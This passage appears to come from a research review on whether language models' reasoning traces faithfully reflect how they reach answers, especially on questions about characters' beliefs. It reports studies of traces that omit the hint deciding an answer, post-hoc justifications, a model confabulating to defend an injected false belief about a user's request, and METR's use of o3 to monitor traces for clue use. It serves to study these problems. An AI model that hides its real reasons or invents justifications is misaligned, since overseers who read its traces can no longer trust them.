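In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have misread the problem, and later that it might have given a point the wrong coordinates. The first step did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second led the model to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, even though the two steps look equally important.

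Only about 2% of steps changed the chance by more than ten percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions with thinking off, and even fewer with thinking on. When language models were asked to find these steps from the text, the best scored a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on solutions with correct ones.

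A step can have zero importance by this measure and still be necessary. If a model's reasoning always includes the point that Ben doesn't know Anna was watching, the step that states it won't change the chance of a correct answer, because every continuation from before that step would include the same point. The answer may still depend on it. The measure identifies only the steps at which the outcome was uncertain, and a step can be important in other ways.

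The same distinction affects another of Du and colleagues' conclusions, that thinking helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. With thinking, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. But the researchers estimated these chances by letting the model finish its reasoning, so a high chance at the start could equally mean that the model reliably works out the solution along the way.

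Their experiment with planted hints is easier to interpret. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, judged whether the narrators of 100 real-life anecdotes were in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict, compared with only 15% when the model was given a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong. The hint had usually determined the verdict before the model wrote anything, so even a trace that mentioned the hint could consist of steps that had no effect on the verdict.

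These results also raise doubts about using human readers as a standard. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), Shen, Wang and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful. They labeled 23% of the traces with correct answers unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. The experts agreed closely, but they could see only the text. Their most common reason for calling a trace unfaithful was a skipped step, which shows a gap in the written argument but doesn't show that the model used a different one.

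### Omitted causes and false ones

Much of the evidence that traces are unfaithful comes from models that weren't trained to reason. Lanham and colleagues tested ordinary chat models, and Turpin and colleagues' experiments predate today's reasoning models. According to Young, a later comparison by Feng and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, although it tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. Jia and Mu say other studies reached the same conclusion. Training models to reason therefore seems to make their traces more faithful, even if the traces still leave out some influences on the answer.

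Leaving something out is also different from giving a false reason. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. A network's computation is spread over many activations at once, so any description of it in sentences omits a great deal. On multi-step questions, many of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them in some models. Traces also mentioned hints much more often when models had a larger budget for reasoning, so one trace that omits a hint doesn't show that the model's traces would never mention it.

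This argument is persuasive for small influences, but less so when the hint decides the answer. If a model switches to option B because of a professor's opinion and writes only about chemistry, it omits the fact a reader most needs. The chemistry may be correct and may have affected the answer, but it doesn't explain the switch.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a different defence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It points out that a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. If the hint takes several steps to work out, the model has to use its trace, and some of the working should appear there.

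To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email contains a brainteaser about a donkey that eats three inches of a piece of pasta and leaves eight, and the reply says to add four to the solution. The solution is 11, so the clue points to 15. METR measured how often a model could work out each clue without a trace. It also paired the clues with maths problems that the model had failed ten times in a row, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

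METR examined 21,272 responses to clues that the models couldn't use without a trace. Only three were plausible cases of a model neither showing its working nor mentioning the clue. The clues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were all trivial for every model tested, which helps explain why models so often didn't mention them.

Under METR's lenient standard, a trace passed if it contained the calculation, even if it gave a false account of where the numbers came from. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", for example, a model could write that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, add 7 and answer 23, and still pass. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even on difficult clues. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the trace contains the working needed to reach the answer, but not that it gives the model's real reason for doing that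 work.

Traces can still be informative when they fail the stricter test. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problems and the models' responses, but not the clues, and asked whether each model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine solutions. It did almost as well on clues that the models could understand without a trace. METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have led them to mention the clues more often than they otherwise would.

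This defence works best for influences that a model needs several steps to act on. It is weaker for simple ones, such as a habit of assuming that story characters are mistaken, because a model can apply them without writing anything down.

### The trace as working memory

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that a trace isn't an explanation. They compare a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think and add one word. The board has to contain whatever the person will need next, but it doesn't have to record how they worked out what to write, and they could write in a private code.

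Their main example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones:

*C*ₙ = *C*₀*C*ₙ₋₁ + *C*₁*C*ₙ₋₂ + … + *C*ₙ₋₁*C*₀

A program can calculate 42, the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, by adding 1×14, 1×5, 2×2, 5×1 and 14×1. If the program writes down each number as it goes, it needs the list to calculate the next number, but the list doesn't explain why the answer is 42. The list doesn't even show which method the program used. Another formula calculates each number from the previous one alone, for example by multiplying 14 by 3 to get 42, and would produce the same list.

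The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who took it literally would get every number wrong. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could similarly serve the model in a way unrelated to its ordinary meaning.

The working-memory view explains several puzzling results. A model can need its trace to reach an answer and still leave out the hint that decided it, because later forward passes can read the hint in the prompt. Traces matter more on harder problems because a single pass can complete less of the computation. A trace can also omit steps a reader would want, as long as the model can do them within one pass.

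The evidence that models use a private code in their traces is much weaker. In Lanham and colleagues' experiment, rewording the traces hardly lowered the models' accuracy, although it should have if they depended on such a code. Models also tend to continue from inserted errors as the ordinary meaning of the words would suggest, as when the altered percentage of television owners led to 6%. These findings come from older or smaller models, and training that rewards only correct answers does not directly encourage readable traces. Still, it seems reasonable so far to assume that the words in a trace usually have their ordinary meaning for the model too.

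Levy and colleagues state as a general fact that traces don't faithfully explain the computation, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. A trace can serve as working memory and also explain the answer, particularly when a problem has many steps and the model writes most of them down. If a trace contains the sentence "Ben does not know that she looked through the window", the model can use that fact in every later pass to answer the question about the cake. However, a reader can't tell from this sentence whether the model inferred the fact from Ben's point of view or copied it from the story.

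## Reading the traces models write on belief questions

The evidence on whether traces are faithful for belief questions comes mainly from one experiment that changed how traces begin and from published sample traces. A reader can check every sentence of a sample trace against the story, but many of these traces can be read in two ways. If a trace contains a mistake and then the matching wrong answer, it may be a faithful record of bad reasoning, or the model may have settled on the answer first and written the mistake to fit it.

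### Starting in Ethan's shoes

Shinoda and colleagues used prefilling, in which they wrote the first words of a model's output and let the model continue from there. For a question about someone called Ethan, the output began "Let's put ourselves in Ethan's shoes." For comparison, they used the opening "Let's think step-by-step."

The table shows accuracy (%) with each opening and with none. The ToMATO results cover only first-order questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, rated the "shoes" trace more faithful, the two traces tied, or the "step-by-step" trace more faithful.

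| Model and benchmark | No opening | "Step-by-step" | "Shoes" | Judge's verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ToMATO | 65.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 17.5, 66.4, 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ToMBench | 49.3 | 48.1 | 52.1 | 25.6, 53.9, 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, ToMATO | 54.9 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 18.2, 67.5, 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, ToMBench | 49.2 | 54.6 | 59.2 | 19.2, 66.8, 14.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, ToMATO | 81.4 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 11.3, 79.5, 9.2 |
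| Llama-3-70B, ToMBench | 66.0 | 61.3 | 68.0 | 9.5, 78.0, 12.5 |

The "shoes" opening did best in every row. Longer traces don't explain this, since Llama-3-8B's traces averaged about the same length with either opening on ToMATO (173 tokens with "shoes" and 168 with the other) and were shorter with "shoes" on ToMBench (125 and 135). The "shoes" opening also didn't just make models assume more often that people are mistaken, since it raised Llama-3-70B's score on ToMATO's second-order questions for both true beliefs (from 74.9% to 79.3%) and false ones (from 62.7% to 67.0%).

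This is good evidence that the words a model writes affect its answers to questions about other minds. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning after the opening matters, because the opening stays in the input and could by itself direct the model's attention to the right person. When Shinoda and colleagues left out the name and used "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", Llama-3-8B's score on ToMATO fell from 62.8% to 29.4%. With another nameless wording, it fell to 16.2%. They conclude that the name guides the model's thoughts. But guessing among four options would score 25%, so many responses probably contained no usable answer, and the drop may be only weak evidence about perspective-taking.

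Shinoda and colleagues compared faithfulness only on questions that the model had answered correctly with both openings. Most comparisons were ties. The "shoes" traces won slightly more often than they lost, except for Llama-3-70B on ToMBench, where they lost more often even though accuracy was 6.7 points higher. Question types with larger accuracy gains tended to have more wins, and the researchers suggest that more faithful thoughts improved the scores.

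However, the judge rated how good the reasoning was, so it could not measure faithfulness, meaning whether that reasoning produced the answer. It was instructed to consider truthfulness, solve the question itself, compare both responses with its own solution and correct any mistakes. The researchers did not alter any traces to see whether the answers changed.

In the main example from Shinoda and colleagues, Liam says Ethan has seemed distant and asks him if everything is okay. Ethan replies that everything is fine. The question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels at that moment. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks Liam is concerned and wants to help, but may be worried about getting involved. With the "step-by-step" opening, Llama-3-8B wrote that Ethan thinks Liam is concerned, but chose an option in which Liam is empathetic and pushing Ethan to open up. They call this trace unfaithful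 because the thought stated in it doesn't match the model's answer.

But the trace does contain a reason for that answer. It quotes Liam saying "Come on, Ethan", which is an attempt to make Ethan open up. Liam says this only after the moment in question, so the model got the timing wrong, and the trace may record that mistake faithfully.

The "shoes" trace looks more like a justification than the other trace does, although it was the one presented as faithful. It reached the right answer with a less convincing argument, which included the claim that Ethan knows Liam might hesitate to get too involved in his personal life. Nothing in the conversation suggests this, and Liam repeatedly offers to help. The claim does match the wording of the correct option, so the model may have chosen the option and then written a reason for it.

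*AffToM* (2026), a benchmark about emotions in scenes with several people, includes a clearer example of the timing mistake. A man in a shop puts on a balaclava and picks up a cleaver, and a woman later sprays him and calls him a bad person. The question is what he believed she thought of him before she sprayed him. The model's trace used her later reaction as evidence of what he had believed before it.

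### Sorting out who knows what

Models sometimes take a character's perspective without being asked to. In one trace that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, Claude had to decide whether a character, Ama, was telling the truth about a conversation. It listed the story's events one by one, including that Ama had been in a rehearsal all morning and so probably didn't know her friend Abi had gone home sick. It then checked Ama's statement against the list and rejected it.

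Another question was whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. Claude wrote that the story gives only Hannah's opinion of what Ama thinks, and that this opinion is about whether Matthias likes Hannah, not whether Hannah likes Matthias. De Haan and colleagues compare this reasoning to prompts such as SimToM, which make a model filter the story before answering.

We can't tell from these examples whether Claude relied on the notes to answer. Unlike in SimToM, the full story was still in Claude's input when it answered. Claude also answered most questions of this kind correctly with thinking off. The published texts are summaries of its reasoning, so some of their tidiness may come from the summarising.

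A trace from DeepSeek-R1 provides better evidence because it isn't a summary. In the story, a friend told Jake that a box labelled "nike shoes" contains toys, and Jake believed him. The model has to say whether it is true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, is delighted to find the box. R1 first reasoned that Jake knows about the toys, so the statement might be false. It then mistook the statement for a fact in the story and concluded that it was true.

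This trace looks like a faithful record of bad reasoning. It shows R1's misreading, and the final answer follows from it. If R1 had been generating text to justify "true" from the start, it probably would not have produced an argument for "false" first.

### A "classic" task and a mislabelled box

In another of de Haan and colleagues' stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. When Adu comes back into the room, he should be able to see the flower on the suitcase. Claude's summary lists these events correctly, but then calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest.

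The summary could be a faithful record, since it contains the assumption that Adu knows only what he saw before he left, which leads to the wrong answer. But Claude also failed this story with thinking off, so it can make the mistake without writing a trace. It may have matched the story to a familiar pattern in the first forward pass and then written out the standard solution. In that case, the trace would still show the pattern Claude relied on, but the numbered steps would have had no effect on the answer.

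De Haan and colleagues doubt that Claude was only matching patterns, because pattern matching wouldn't explain why reasoning models also improve on other kinds of test. That is a reasonable defence of the models' general ability, but it doesn't explain this answer, in which Claude never considered whether Adu could see the flower.

The mislabelled box is the clearest case of a justification. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on it. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, then explained that the label would override his memory. Because the explanation came after the answer, it can't have helped Claude reach that answer.

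When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude dropped its original reason and changed its answer to toys, pointing out that Jake had put them there himself. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude could solve the problem but didn't do so reliably. But Claude began its reply with "You're right to question this!", so it may have treated the question as a hint that it was wrong.

### Five kinds of mistake

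Gong and colleagues read the traces behind wrong answers on their three benchmarks and sorted the mistakes into five types. The examples below are based on their simplified versions. The last column gives this report's judgement, not theirs, of which reading each example supports.

| Type of mistake | Example | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | The model picks the red basket because it "sounds plausible", though nothing in the story supports it. | Justification, because the reason is too vague to have singled out the basket |
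| State tracking | The last move put the object in X, so Owen believes it is in X, though he had already left. | Faithful record, because this mistake leads to exactly this answer |
| Perspective attribution | Asked what A thinks B thinks, the model reasons that A saw the object in Y, so B must think it is in Y. | Faithful record, because models often confuse perspectives in this way |
| Discourse misinterpretation | Someone claimed that the object is in X, so it is there and everyone knows it. | Faithful record, because believing every claim would produce this answer |
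| Common sense and causes | The conversation looks like a negotiation, so the other person must be cautious. | Justification, because the same idea could support many other answers |

Even the three examples that suggest traces faithfully record a model's reasoning are far from conclusive. Models also confuse perspectives when they write no trace, as You and colleagues found, so a model might have made this mistake before writing anything.

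An experiment on logic puzzles shows that settling a model's answer in advance can produce the same kind of trace. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers steered a model's activations towards a chosen answer before it wrote its reasoning. One puzzle states that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament and asks whether Ada could have finished first. Without steering, the model answered no. When steered towards yes, it wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada could have come first. The conclusion follows from the false step, so a reader would probably blame that step for the wrong answer, but the steering caused both the step and the answer.

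Gong and colleagues also don't report how common each type of mistake is, or how often the same mistakes occur in traces that end in right answers. If the mistakes are just as common in those traces, they can't explain why the other answers were wrong. This is plausible, since models that Wu and colleagues had rewarded only for their final answers often answered correctly despite errors in their reasoning steps.

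### Looking for a reason to choose an option

Gong and colleagues separately describe models searching the list of options for a reason to pick one, a habit they blame for lower scores when options are shown. A trace that openly does this can still be faithful if the model does choose by comparing the options with the story. The comparison would be a justification only if the model had already chosen, as a probe suggested DeepSeek-R1 had when it went through the same four options three times.

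Some models look for answer options even when they are shown none. In the Think-to-Match experiment, which hid the options during thinking, one model was given a story about a manager, Li Yun, who wants to get his employee Zhang Wei a good evaluation. Li Yun reads Zhang Wei's review form, then nods to him as he walks past. When asked why Li Yun nodded, the model reasoned that the nod was a sign of support. It then made up four options and favoured the one it had called "To show support".

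The real options didn't mention support. When the program revealed them and prompted the model to choose by intuition, the model immediately picked the correct one, that Li Yun wanted to tell Zhang Wei about a high evaluation. Everything in the trace may be true, but it is incomplete. It includes reasons for interpreting the nod as supportive, but none for choosing this option over the one in which Li Yun is just saying hello.

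### Changing one belief in the trace

A more decisive test would be to edit a belief in the model's own trace, have the model continue from the altered step, as in Jia and Mu's experiments on other kinds of question, and check whether the answer matches the edited belief or the story.

In the cake story, the answer to the first-order question "Where does Ben think the cake is?" is "the fridge", because Ben left before Cara moved the cake to the cupboard. Suppose the model's trace says that Ben had left, and researchers change that sentence to "Ben was still in the kitchen when Cara moved the cake." If the model then answers "the cupboard", it has followed the edited trace, whereas "the fridge" would mean it has followed the story. The edited sentence mentions neither the fridge nor the cupboard, so the model can't copy the answer from it.

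A fourth-order version needs a longer story. Anna, Ben, Cara and Dan are in the kitchen, and the cake is in a tin. Anna leaves. Ben moves the cake to the fridge, then to a drawer, and leaves. Cara moves it to the cupboard and leaves. Dan moves it to the oven and leaves. Where does Dan think Cara thinks Ben thinks Anna thinks the cake is?

The answer is the tin. Researchers could change "Anna left before Ben moved the cake" to "Anna left between Ben's two moves", which would make the answer the fridge. The fridge isn't the answer to any shallower version of the question, so a model that answered one of those instead would give a different location.

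| Result | Meaning at first order | Meaning at fourth order |
|---|---|---|
| The answer follows the edited trace | The model uses what it wrote even when it could probably have answered from the story alone. This would be strong evidence that the trace matters. | The model needs its trace as working memory. This is the expected result if one forward pass can't do all the work. |
| The answer follows the story, with no visible correction | The model didn't need that sentence. The original trace could still describe its reasoning accurately. | The model worked out a hard answer in some way that it didn't write down. This would be strong evidence against relying on the trace. |
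| The model points out the error and follows the story | The model reads its trace and checks it against the story. | The same, and the model can work out the nested belief again. |
| The model gives some other answer | The edit probably confused the model. | The edit may have confused the model, or it may have lost track of the layers anyway. |

The test would need controls, because the cake really is in the cupboard in the first story and models sometimes report the real location by mistake. Researchers would have to compare the results with those from unedited traces and from traces with an irrelevant detail changed. They would also have to check that the model hadn't written the answer before the edited sentence.

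The fourth-order story also has a weakness, because a model can answer by finding where the cake was when Anna left. If its answer followed the edit, that would show that it used the written fact about Anna, but not that it kept four perspectives apart. Stories from HopToM, some of which include secret observers, would better test whether it can keep perspectives apart.

Even a clear result would not show that the model wrote the sentence about Ben by working out what Ben saw. To test that, researchers could change the story and check whether the sentence in the trace changes accordingly. Zhong and colleagues did change details in stories, but they measured whether the answers changed.

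### The closest experiments so far

Nobody appears to have published the edited-belief test on belief questions. The closest experiment is in *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026). It tested Jev, a model that selects from a list of answers and writes no trace, on questions from nine theory-of-mind benchmarks. The researchers attached one supporting reason to a right answer and another to a wrong answer, then swapped the reasons.

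On 249 questions that Jev had answered correctly before, it scored 96.4% without reasons, 99.0% with each reason attached to its own answer, and 25.3% with the reasons swapped. It scored 96.8% with neutral text, so the extra length didn't cause the drop. Swapped reasons can therefore make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. But Jev didn't write these reasons, and each was attached to a particular option, so the result doesn't show that a model would follow an edited belief in its own trace.

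In a related experiment, eight models chose from every combination of answer and reason. All eight picked the right reason with a wrong answer more often than the right answer with a wrong reason (23.8% versus 13.0% for Llama-3.1-8B). A model's response can therefore contain a correct reason and an answer that doesn't fit it.

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers edited the trace itself, but the belief they planted was about what the user wanted. The user asked for a haiku, and the researchers inserted text into the trace of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 suggesting that the user had also asked for French. The model adopted this instruction and, when asked if it was sure, insisted that the request was real. In one case, its output later returned to English while its trace still contained the false belief. If the same can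 happen with beliefs about characters, researchers would need to check the rest of the trace as well as the answer.

Two other studies directly changed the beliefs represented in models built to predict people's behaviour. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the model predicted a lower chance that a person was heading to a destination when it was made to represent that person as believing the destination was closed. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) reports that reversing strongly held beliefs changed the predicted actions much more than reversing uncertain ones. Both models stored beliefs separately and were trained to predict behaviour from them. A language model's reasoning trace is not guaranteed to affect its answer in this way, so the trace's influence has to be measured.
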